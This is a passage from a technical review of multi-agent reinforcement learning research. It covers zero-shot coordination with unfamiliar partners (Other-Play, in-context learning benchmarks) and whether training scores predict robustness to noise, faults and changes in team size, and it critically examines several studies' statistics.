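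All these schedules are based on the assumption that larger teams face harder problems. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022) disputes this. When agents only have to cover a few landmarks, a large enough team succeeds even by moving at random, so a small team may be the harder case. The paper's method, SPMARL, chooses the number of agents according to how the team is learning. The researchers report that a learned schedule outperformed hand-designed ones. Starting small would also be the wrong order in the pushing task of Büchi and colleagues, where each extra agent makes the package easier to move.

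Gains from a curriculum that starts with easier tasks can be uncertain. In the kitchen benchmark, teams that had trained in five easy and five medium kitchens scored 0.65 in the next five hard ones, compared with 0.33 for teams that had trained only in hard kitchens. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and there was no clear difference for medium kitchens.

Success at the final team size also doesn't show that the agents can still work in a smaller team. Each stage continues training from the last, as fine-tuning does in the kitchens, so skills from earlier stages may fade. An operator whose fleet shrinks when robots break down would have to retest the final policy at smaller sizes or keep including those sizes in training.

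## Experiments on adapting to unfamiliar partners without further training

In the kitchen experiments above, a cook trained with each new partner for 100 million steps. A warehouse robot that meets a machine from another supplier has no time for that and must use the parameters it already has. *Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating without any prior agreement with partners one has never trained with. *Zero-shot coordination* is a narrower problem, in which the agents' designers agree on a training method in advance but the agents first meet in the test.

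### Conventions that only one team knows

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to explain why agents that trained together fail with unfamiliar partners. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and the tenth gives 0.9, but only if both players choose the same one.

In *self-play*, agents train together. They settle on one of the nine 1.0 levers and earn 1.0 every time. A second pair, trained separately, is equally likely to settle on any of the nine. If the two pairs swap partners, the new partners choose the same lever one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. Self-play never leads to this choice because the other levers earn more with a familiar partner.

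A team of warehouse robots can also develop such a convention, for example that the robot coming from the west always gives way. The rule works until a robot joins from a team that settled on the opposite one.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

The levers that pay 1.0 differ only in their labels. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the return of two policies that train together. *Other-Play* instead maximises

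average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Suppose both agents choose the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise a particular 1.0 lever. Relabelling moves the partner's 1.0 lever to a random one of the nine, so the objective is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. It is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1. In practice, the software gives each agent its own random relabelling in every training episode, and the agents can't build a convention on labels that keep changing.

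Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that if one of two designers uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too. The proof doesn't cover partners trained in other ways. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent earns nothing with a self-play agent, less than the 0.11 that two separately trained self-play agents earn together.

Their main experiment uses Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries. (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) uses the same 120, but builds them into the agent's network.)

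The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and then paired each agent with the other eleven, which is called *cross-play*. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
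| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The auxiliary task on its own helped at least as much as Other-Play, even though it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu, Lerer and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on facts about the cards instead of secret signals. Other-Play also fails to remove some secret signals. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours doesn't change this rule because it treats them all alike.

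The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When both agents were given the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in 3. The test was small, but the difference is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.004). The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score with such similar agents is a poor guide to how an agent will do with people.

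A partner from another company would also have different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play. They wrote 22 versions of the training program, varying details such as the type of memory and the learning rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. The test game was Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. Agents averaged 4.85 points with partners from different versions and 4.89 with partners from the same version. The small difference is reassuring, but the researchers had first discarded 11 of the 22 versions because their agents played badly even with their training partners. One team also wrote all the versions, and code from independent companies would probably differ more.

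Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They use *k-level reasoning* instead, in which each level of agent learns the best response to the level below, starting from a very simple player. The Other-Play researchers had tried this and scored no more than 2.5 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues trained all levels at the same time and report results competitive with other methods, including when paired with a bot that imitates human play.

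K-level reasoning still fails in the lever game. With a partner that chooses at random, each 1.0 lever earns 0.10 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so a level-1 agent picks arbitrarily among the nine 1.0 levers. K-level reasoning probably works better in Hanabi because hints have a literal meaning, which gives independently trained agents a common starting point.

### Training with many partners

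Another remedy is to train an agent with a varied population of partners. *Fictitious Co-Play* trains several teams from different random starts and saves each one at several stages, so the population includes both unskilled and skilled partners. *BRDiv* trains partners to differ by rewarding each one for scoring high with its own *best response* (the policy that earns the most with that partner) and low with the other partners' best responses.

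Training with varied partners isn't enough to solve the lever game. If the training partners are spread evenly over the nine 1.0 levers, no choice earns more than 0.11 on average in a single round. But an agent with memory that plays several rounds with the same partner can copy the partner's last choice. With a partner that always pulls the same lever, it earns 0.11 on average in the first round and 1.0 in every later one, or 9.11 over ten rounds. This works only if the partner doesn't also adapt. Two agents that both copy will keep swapping levers and never match, unless they matched in the first round.

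In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training with varied partners often fails to produce reliable cooperation with new ones. Their method creates virtual versions of the environment with some states blocked, exposing the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. They report strong results, including with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens in Overcooked.

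Studies like these usually choose their own test partners, so their scores are hard to compare. *JaxAHT* (2026) provides a common set of partners for Overcooked, Hanabi and Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents gather food together. When algorithms were compared with equal computing budgets and separately tuned settings, none was consistently best.

That comparison also corrects for the partner's ability by dividing the team's return by the return that a best response gets with the same partner. An agent whose team gets 30 when 40 is possible scores 75%, while one whose team gets 9 when 10 is possible scores 90%, although its partner is much weaker. The correction depends on a good estimate of the best response's return, and the study found that training a best response from scratch often gives an estimate that is too low. If the estimate is 32 when the true value is 40, the first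 agent's score rises from 75% to 94%.

### Recognising the partner during play

An agent trained with many kinds of partner can try to recognise which kind it is facing. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019), each agent trains several policies for a fixed list of scenarios, plus a predictor that uses local information to choose among the policies during execution. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead builds its list by grouping training partners according to their cross-play performance. Partners who fit none of the groups remain a problem for any such method.

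*Partner modelling* replaces the list with a numerical code that a network infers from the history of play, as in context conditioning. Whether this helps depends on the task. JaxAHT found benefits mainly where partners stick to particular roles, such as only fetching onions. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) found that ordinary agents with a memory learn to model their partner without special training, but only under "collaborative pressure", when the best policy depends on the partner's hidden characteristics. For example, a robot gains nothing by identifying its partner if it should take the nearest shelf whoever the partner is.

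Partners are harder to recognize when they are often out of view. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses both agents' views during training to teach a network what the partner is like. During execution, the agent infers this from its own view alone. Other networks estimate where the hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. The method had the highest average score on all three benchmarks in the study, and a test with people also supported it.

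### Sequence models and scripted partners

*In-context reinforcement learning* makes the fewest assumptions about partners. A transformer predicts the next action from a long record of recent play, called its *context*. Its parameters stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the growing record. This method has worked for single agents on new tasks.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ICRL4AHT to test whether the approach also works with new partners. It uses OvercookedV2, a revised version of the game meant to require more real coordination. Each cook sees only the 5×5 cells around it, and the recipe can change after every correct delivery. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some kitchens, the cooks must press a button to see the recipe, which deducts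 5 points.

The researchers first created 80 training partners with Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv and two related methods. They trained a fresh PPO agent with each partner and recorded how it improved from beginner to expert. Three methods then learned from these records:

- *Algorithm Distillation* (AD) predicts the recorded agent's next action from its history. Because the agent improves over the record, the transformer is supposed to learn how to improve.
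- The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) sees a sample of play and predicts what the fully trained agent would do.
- *AMAGO-Offline* learns from the same records but maximises return instead of imitating actions.

The test partners are scripted and come in four families of five variants each. They typically choose a different action from the trained partners in more than half of all situations. *Recipe-aware* partners look up the recipe but accomplish the least on their own. *Territory* partners keep to one part of the kitchen, and some variants block passages or hoard items. *Assembly-line* partners specialise in jobs such as fetching ingredients or delivering soup. *Utility-greedy* partners always do the most valuable job within reach and need little help.

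The partner track uses these scripts in six familiar kitchens, and the layout track uses them in two new ones. The new kitchens resemble training kitchens, but the pot, the serving area or the recipe display is in a different place. Every partner plays 100 episodes, and the table gives the average return.

| Track | AD | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kitchens, new partners | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
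| New kitchens, new partners | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

On this evidence, none of the three methods is clearly better than an agent that acts at random. Their average return over the last 20 of the 100 episodes was also hardly higher than over the first 20, so the agents did not adapt to their partners.

### Where the agents failed

Jing and colleagues write in their abstract that these methods frequently do worse than random play on both tracks. For familiar kitchens, their detailed results don't support this:

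| Familiar kitchen | AD | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coord simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Coord ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Test simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Demo simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Demo wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Test wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |

AD and DPT match or beat random play in five kitchens and fall far below it in one, *Test wide*. Without that kitchen, the averages are 11.3 for AD, 12.0 for DPT and 8.9 for random play. The study's text gives different overall averages of 9.1 for AD, 12.4 for DPT and 5.5 for random play. These seem to be copying errors, since each figure appears in the detailed results as another method's score in a single kitchen.

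However, the results from the first four kitchens are weak evidence about cooperation. AD and DPT have almost identical scores there with every family of partner: 0 with the first two, 10 to 12 with assembly-line partners and exactly 40 with utility-greedy ones. Two different methods would be unlikely to score so similarly if their agents were contributing, so the partners probably earned all the points. Even the learned agents' advantage over random play in *Coord simple* may not reflect cooperation. It is about 5 points with each family, the amount deducted for pressing the recipe button once. The random agent probably pressed it about once per episode, and the learned agents didn't. An agent that stands still would have been a useful comparison.

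The learned agents clearly affected scores in the other two kitchens. In *Demo wide*, even utility-greedy partners earned 0.8 points with a random agent, compared with 10.8 with AD and 11.5 with DPT. In *Test wide*, DPT averaged −23.4 points with recipe-aware partners. Each wrong soup carried a 20-point penalty, so the DPT agents had probably learned to cook and deliver but not to follow the recipe. The random agent avoided the penalty by delivering nothing.

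The clearest case of interference comes from the layout track. In the new version of a very small kitchen, where the pot and the serving area had swapped sides, utility-greedy partners earned 17.9 points with a random agent but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT. The AD and DPT agents may have kept to their old routes and got in the way of a partner that could have done the job alone.

### Longer memories and larger models

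The default context of 500 steps covers five test episodes. Each training record runs to 146 episodes and ends at a return of about 40. If the return rises evenly, it gains only about one point over five episodes, so AD's context rarely contains any improvement that it could learn to reproduce. The short context might explain the flat curves, although the results did not change fundamentally when Jing and colleagues tried contexts of up to 10,000 steps, or 100 episodes. In *Test wide*, going from 500 to 2,000 steps moved DPT from −15.9 to −8.7 and AD from −7.9 to −8.8, so both were still worse than doing nothing.

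Model size also made little difference. Going from 4 layers and 20,000 training steps to 12 wider layers and 100,000 steps raised scores modestly with new partners and less in new kitchens, and the curves stayed flat. Replacing AD's transformer with a recurrent memory changed the average by less than 1.5 points in each of four kitchens.

The agents may also have lacked information, since they can't see a partner outside their 5×5 view. To check this, the researchers gave AD and DPT the partner's previous action. In *Test wide*, this raised AD from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT from −15.9 to −11.8. Across all familiar kitchens, AD improved from 8.1 to 9.0, but in the new kitchens it fell from 2.6 to −0.5. (One change, from −23.4 to −14.5, is an improvement, although the study describes it as a deterioration.) Evidently, knowing what the partner did wasn't enough for the agents to work out how to respond.

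The most informative check used new partners trained the same way as the 80 in the records. Scores were moderately better than with scripted partners, but the agents still didn't improve over the episodes. The unfamiliar scripts therefore explain part of the low scores but not the lack of adaptation.

Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer what kind of partner they have. Another possible explanation, at least in the four kitchens where the agents seem to have contributed nothing, is simpler: the agents hadn't learned to do their own share of the cooking. If so, their scores can't be used to tell whether they recognised their partners. Training a policy directly with the scripted partners would help to separate the two explanations by showing how many points an agent could score if it knew exactly whom it was working with.

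### Looking up what others did before

A year earlier, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, reported much better results with a method called MRDG. It controls one agent and works as follows:

1. During training, the software stores what the other agents observed and did. An encoder translates their observations into the learner's point of view.
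2. At each step, the learner searches this memory for situations like its own present one. For each of the other agents, it retrieves several actions and keeps the most common.
3. A hypernetwork turns these actions, together with a numerical code for each agent's position in the team, into the first two layers of the learner's policy.

The learner trains with partners from a growing pool of earlier policies. In StarCraft, it trained in battles of three against three and eight against eight marines and was tested in five against six. In Overcooked, it trained in four of the original kitchens and was tested in the fifth, *Coordination Ring*. The three comparison methods cover the remedies described above. *RPM* trains with a varied pool of partners, *CSP* classifies the partner and selects a policy, and *ODITS* infers a code for the partner's behaviour.

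| Method | StarCraft win rate | Overcooked score |
|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 76% ± 6 | 205 ± 18 |
| CSP | 58% ± 3 | 162 ± 61 |
| RPM | 41% ± 6 | 158 ± 56 |
| ODITS | 29% ± 14 | 155 ± 48 |

These are averages over four training runs. The StarCraft advantage is convincing, but the 43-point gap in Overcooked could be chance because the rival methods' results vary so much. MRDG also had the highest average in six games from Melting Pot, a collection in which agents' interests partly conflict. In one of them, *Stag Hunt*, removing the hypernetwork reduced MRDG's reward from 14.6 to 7.0, and removing the pool of partners reduced it to 7.9.

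It is less clear that the method recognises its partners. According to the published formula, the hypernetwork receives the sum of the retrieved actions and position codes. The sum of the codes depends only on the number of agents, so this input doesn't show which agent took which action. The published training algorithm also fills the memory with the behaviour of training partners. Unless the memory records new partners during the test, the learner retrieves what its training partners would have done.

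### Why the two studies disagree

The MRDG and ICRL4AHT studies used very different tests. MRDG's test partners were fixed policies that it had not trained with, though they may come from the same pool as its training partners. This resembles the milder check in ICRL4AHT, where agents scored higher than they did with scripted partners. MRDG learned by playing with its partners, whereas AD, DPT and AMAGO-Offline learned only from records of other agents' play. MRDG also trained in four kitchens before being tested in a fifth, while each new kitchen in ICRL4AHT had only one corresponding training kitchen.

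The baselines also differ, since MRDG is compared with other learned methods, not with random play. In *Coordination Ring*, a capable partner may deliver many soups alone, and in StarCraft the other four marines may win some battles whatever the fifth does. Part of each score could therefore come from the partners, as seems to happen in ICRL4AHT. The original Overcooked also deducts no points for a wrong soup, so an agent that misunderstands its task can't score below zero, whereas in OvercookedV2 it can.

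Finally, Wang, Jin and colleagues measure average performance with new partners, not improvement over repeated episodes with the same partner. A policy can score well on average because it suits most partners, even if it can't tell them apart. Always choosing the 0.9 lever is an extreme example. Such a policy may be enough if partners differ little, but it can't learn to exploit a particular partner's strengths over repeated episodes.

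A simple experiment would test whether an agent adapts to its partner. After the agent has played several episodes with partner A, the experimenter replaces its memory with one from episodes with partner B and lets it continue playing with A. If the agent had adapted to A, its score should drop and then recover as it gathers new experience with A. If the score stays the same, the agent was not using what it had learned about its partner.

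## Whether a high score in training conditions predicts robustness

An operator choosing between several trained teams often knows only their scores in training conditions. The choice is easy if the team with the highest score also copes best with noise and faults. Li, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by disturbing thousands of trained teams and comparing the results with their scores in training conditions.

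### Thousands of teams and thirteen disturbances

The study covers 18 tasks in four simulators:

- In six tasks, two robot hands push, turn, stack or throw objects.
- In six, small drones fly to targets or hold a formation, sometimes among obstacles.
- In three, agents control traffic signals at 25 crossings or the speeds of a line of cars.
- In three, solar inverters (6, 22 or 38 of them) keep the voltage of a power network within limits.

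Li and colleagues call these real-world environments because they are modelled on real robots or built from real data. The label fits the traffic tasks least, since the researchers left out Monaco, the one task with a real street network. They excluded it because its agents differ from one another in what they observe and do.

They trained teams with MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG, changing one of 15 settings at a time, such as network size or learning rate. They count 34 configurations and five random seeds for each. Every team then took 27 tests: one without any disturbance, 13 with a disturbance present and 13 after a disturbance had ended. This gives

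5 × 18 × 34 = 3,060 trained teams, and 3,060 × 27 = 82,620 tests.

The study describes all 82,620 as experiments, but they are repeated tests of the same 3,060 teams. The results are not independent, because a badly trained team will do badly in most of its 27 tests. The calculation also doesn't account for the three algorithms. Trying every listed setting with every algorithm it applies to would take about 70 configurations per task, so the number of trained teams may be higher.

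| What changes | How | Number of disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | random noise, errors computed to mislead the agent at each step, or errors chosen by a trained attacker | 3 for all agents, 3 for a single agent |
| Actions | random actions, the worst available action, or actions chosen by a trained attacker | 3 for all agents, 3 for a single agent |
| Environment | different masses, speeds, obstacles, electricity demand and so on | 1 |

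Disturbances have a strength of 0.1 if they affect all agents and 0.2 if they affect one. When the disturbance is to actions, the strength is the probability that the disturbed policy chooses the action at a given step. The appendix instead gives a probability of 1 for a trained attacker that controls one agent, which would be a far harsher test.

To test changes in the environment, the researchers drew 50 random combinations of parameters and reported the worst result. Part of the drop in score is therefore due to chance, because the worst of 50 runs would fall below the average even if nothing had changed.

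### Robustness and resilience as formulas

If u is a disturbance drawn from a set 𝒰, the two measures are

J_robust(π) = average over u of E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ], from an ordinary starting state, with u present throughout;

The resilience of a policy π is J_resilience(π) = average over u of E[ Σ γᵗrₜ for t ≥ t_u ], where each disturbance u leaves the system in state s_u at time t_u and no further disturbance follows.

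Suppose two warehouse teams each deliver 100 shelves an hour with clean cameras. With dirty cameras, team A delivers 50 and team B delivers 85, so only B is robust. But only A is resilient. In the first hour after the cameras are cleaned, with robots still scattered in the wrong aisles, A delivers 95 shelves, while B delivers 55 because its robots never trained from such positions and block each other.

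Li and colleagues found a real example of each among their drones. In one task, two drones with misleading observations reached the area around their targets but could not hold their positions. Once the disturbance ended, they flew to their targets without trouble, so they were resilient but not robust. In another task, two drones reached a shared target despite more and larger obstacles. When they then started close to the target with the usual obstacles, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both struggled to settle. They were robust but not resilient. (The appendix has the headings of these two cases the wrong way round.)

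The resilience measure partly depends on robustness. Each team starts its recovery from the state it reached under the disturbance, so a team that coped well usually has less to recover from. Comparing only the ability to recover would require starting all teams from the same disturbed states.

### How closely the scores agree

The researchers used the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 if two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Scores in training conditions correlated strongly with performance in changed environments, with correlations of more than 0.88 for robustness and 0.95 for resilience. Across the disturbances, the correlation weakened as the damage grew.

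The study also reports 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. These numbers measure how regularly the correlation between nominal and disturbed scores weakens as disturbances become more severe, not how strong that correlation is. Suppose three disturbances lower scores by 10%, 40% and 70%, and nominal scores correlate with disturbed scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. These points lie on a straight line, so severity predicts the strength of the correlation perfectly, even though nominal scores predict disturbed scores poorly under the worst disturbance.

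A weaker correlation is still useful. If nominal scores and scores under the disturbance are jointly normal with correlation r, then in a random pair of teams, the one with the higher nominal score also scores higher under the disturbance with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation | Chance that the nominally better team is also better when disturbed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
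| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0 | 50% |

An operator with no other information should therefore still pick the team with the higher nominal score, as long as the correlation is positive.

The correlations may also overstate how well nominal scores distinguish between good teams. Some settings can ruin training, and a team that has learned little scores badly with or without a disturbance. If 30 competent teams had unrelated nominal and disturbed scores, and 4 failed teams were five standard deviations worse on both, the correlation over all 34 would be about 0.72, but it wouldn't help anyone choose among the 30. Li and colleagues report that one change of setting could alter nominal performance by as much as 190%, so the quality of training varied widely. A correlation among only the better half of the teams would be more relevant to an operator.

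Severe disturbances cause the opposite problem. If every team fails, the scores bunch together near zero and the correlation falls, whatever the teams' merits. This happened when Kim and colleagues tested their method, LEICA, and MAPPO with faulty actions. LEICA's lead was statistically significant when 10% or 20% of actions failed, but not at 40%, where neither method won any battles against new opponents. A weak correlation in such a test shows only that the test is too hard to tell the teams apart, not that good nominal training is useless.

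### Protection against one disturbance and not another

A team of robots that copes with noisy cameras may still fail when its wheels slip. To see how common this is, Li and colleagues correlated teams' scores under each disturbance with their scores under every other. Scores correlated less when the two disturbances affected different categories (observations, actions or the environment) than when they affected the same one. They also correlated less when one disturbance affected a single agent and the other affected all agents. The researchers describe the categories as uncorrelated, but their tests show only that some correlations are lower than others.

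The difference between observations, actions and the environment is better supported than the difference between one agent and all agents. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, and the 12 that affect observations or actions form 66, but the published statistics imply 156 and 144 values. The tests seem to include most pairs twice, which makes differences look more certain than they are. If every value was counted exactly twice, the first difference would remain significant after a correction, but the second would not. The second comparison also varies the strength of the disturbances, which are twice as strong when they affect a single agent.

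The best algorithm also depended on the type of disturbance. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. MADDPG adds random noise to its actions throughout training, so it is already trained with disturbed actions. The researchers attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critics, but MADDPG also has centralised critics, so they cannot explain the difference.

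The timing of a change can matter as much as the kind of change, at least for single robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by large pretrained networks, compares changes made before a run with similar changes made during it. One network succeeded in 56.7% of runs when an object's target location was changed before the run, but in only 29.2% when it was changed during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with success in 6.3% of runs when the change came before the run and 60.8% when it came during it.

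### Training settings

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a setting had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. On average over the tasks, these choices improved results:

- a critic that learns faster than the policy, so that it keeps up with the behaviour it has to judge;
- *Leaky ReLU*, which passes on a small fraction of a negative input, instead of *ReLU*, which turns it into zero;
- more random exploration with MAPPO and HAPPO.

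Three common choices made results worse: parameter sharing, *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) and *PopArt*. GAE evaluates an action by blending the critic's predictions over several later steps. PopArt keeps rescaling the critic's targets as the level of reward changes.

The significance tests don't show that these choices affect robustness in particular. Most have 162 pairs of results, which matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures (nominal score, robustness and resilience). If the tests pooled the three measures, a setting that simply makes training more successful would test as significant. The test for parameter sharing also has 162 pairs, although HAPPO doesn't support sharing, according to the appendix.

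Li and colleagues tested the three harmful choices on other benchmarks, using MAPPO. The table gives average rewards over five seeds, first with all three choices on and then with one switched off. In the MuJoCo tasks, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated body.

| Task | All on | GAE off | PopArt off | Sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world, Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.39 | −11.39 | −11.40 |
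| Particle world, Spread | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2 stalkers and 3 zealots | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| MuJoCo, Ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

GAE and PopArt were very useful in MuJoCo and made little difference in most of the other tasks. Parameter sharing helped in StarCraft, where the units are alike, and hurt in MuJoCo, where the joints have different functions. In the main study, it also helped the similar agents in the traffic tasks once the researchers had tuned the other settings. "Avoid parameter sharing" is therefore poor general advice, and the study's table of recommendations limits it to teams with different kinds of agent.

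Settings that helped on their own didn't always help in combination. The researchers changed several settings together and fitted a regression to see how much of each one's separate effect remained. The fast critic kept its benefit. Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off had negative weights overall, which suggests that their separate gains disappeared or reversed. An operator can't assume that the benefits will add up when all the listed settings are adopted together.

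### Were the gains measured on new conditions?

For each task, Li and colleagues looked for the combination of settings with the highest total of nominal score, robustness and resilience. Compared with the default settings, these combinations raised the three measures by an average of 52.60%, 34.78% and 60.34%, respectively. However, they chose the settings using the same measures they report, and they describe no separate set of disturbances for the final test. The gains are likely to be smaller under conditions that were not used to choose the settings.

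Early stopping has the same problem. During training, the software regularly tested each team and saved the version with the highest total of the three measures. This version beat the last one by 2.85% in nominal score, 13.62% in robustness and 2.48% in resilience. It is certain to be no worse than the last version only on the tests used to select it, though the researchers state this without that limit. If 20 versions are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points above the true level on average. An operator would also need to know the likely disturbances in advance to use this rule.

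Li and colleagues applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a robust training method that had played no part in choosing them. Compared with ERNIE under default settings, its nominal score rose by 89.43%, its robustness by 65.83% and its resilience by 82.96%. The settings therefore helped in new training runs, which suggests that the gains are not just luck. But the tasks were the same, and Li and colleagues mention no new disturbances. Since protection against one kind of disturbance carries over poorly to others, a better check would be to choose settings using disturbed observations and then test them with disturbed actions.

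The percentages also don't show how many points the teams gained. Each gain is divided by the difference between the default team and an untrained one:

relative gain = (new score − default score) / (default score − untrained score).

If an untrained team scores 0 and tuning raises the score in training conditions from 10 to 15, the gain is 50%. If tuning raises the score under a disturbance from 2 to 3.2, the gain is 60%, although it is only 1.2 points rather than 5. Small starting scores probably also explain why single settings could change robustness by up to 1,123%, since the default team may be hardly better than an untrained one under a severe disturbance.

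### Equal scores, different teams

Scores in training conditions can't distinguish between teams that have all reached the maximum. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained five-player football teams against a scripted opponent. In some teams, all players shared a policy, while others used DiCo, which gives each player an individual correction. The best team of each kind scored in almost every match against the scripted opponent. When these two teams played 10,000 matches against each other, the DiCo team won 50.6%. The rest include draws, because a match ends after 500 steps even without a goal.

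In a second experiment, teams with the same score differed in how well they handled a later change. Each team was a pair of linked robots of different sizes, with either separate policies or a shared one. They had to pass through two gaps while training continued. Both kinds of team succeeded when both gaps were wide, and both dropped to about 50% when one gap narrowed. The robots with separate policies then learned to send the larger one through the wider gap, but those with a shared policy never did. When the researchers widened the gap again, both kinds of team returned to their original score, so this difference didn't show up in the reward. When the gap narrowed a second time, the teams with separate policies lost nothing, while those with a shared policy fell to 50% again.

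A measure of behaviour called *system neural diversity* did reveal the hidden skill. It compares what each pair of agents would do given the same observation and averages the differences. It stayed high in the team with separate policies after the gap widened. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, 2023) likewise reports that the measure detects such skills when reward doesn't. However, high diversity doesn't prove resilience, because agents can also differ in useless ways. In two-player football, teams with no limit on their diversity did worse than teams with a moderate amount.

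### Team size, goals and partners

None of the 13 disturbances in the study by Li and colleagues adds or removes an agent, or gives the team a different task. The environmental ranges include the limits of acceptable voltage and a few reward weights, such as the penalty for collisions. But these vary together with physical conditions and produce a single worst-case score, so their effect can't be separated. The study's correlations therefore apply to noise, faults and altered surroundings, not to changes in team size or task.

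No published study appears to correlate scores in training conditions with performance after a change of team size or goal across many trained teams. Some smaller results on team size are relevant. *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) reports success rates for policies trained with five agents and run with two to eight. The agents had to cover landmarks, form a shape or line up, with unrestricted or restricted communication.

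| Task and communication | 2 agents | 3 | 4 | 5 (training) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, unrestricted | 89% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 83% | 65% | 41% |
| Coverage, restricted | 84% | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| Formation, unrestricted | 1% | 9% | 98% | 100% | 91% | 21% | 1% |
| Formation, restricted | 1% | 68% | 99% | 99% | 34% | 30% | 8% |
| Line, unrestricted | 0% | 0% | 57% | 99% | 81% | 45% | 16% |
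| Line, restricted | 0% | 16% | 76% | 99% | 45% | 16% | 8% |

All six success rates lie between 98% and 100% with five agents, but they range from 1% to 74% with eight. A nominal score near 100% therefore did not guarantee success with eight agents, but six policies across three tasks are too few to estimate a correlation, and their nominal scores hardly differ. A harder training task, on which good teams score between 50% and 90%, would better test whether nominal scores predict robustness.

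The loss of a teammate can be just as damaging. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary QMIX won 0% of games in one StarCraft battle when one allied unit was disabled. The paper's method, which trains agents with disrupted interactions, remained effective in such tests.

Some evidence also links higher training scores to better performance in new conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose tasks differ in the number of agents, larger networks did better on both training and test tasks until both scores levelled off. This suggests that networks that are too small do badly on both. The result doesn't help an operator choose between two networks that are both large enough.

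The similarity between an agent's training partner and a new partner may predict how well the agent works with the new partner better than its nominal score does. In the Hanabi experiments above, training methods with almost equal nominal scores differed widely in cross-play. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) measures how often the two partners would take the same action when playing with the agent. This similarity had a strong linear correlation with the cross-play score. However, an operator needs the new partner's policy, or at least a record of how it acts, to calculate the similarity before the two agents start working together.

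## What the standard benchmarks do and do not test

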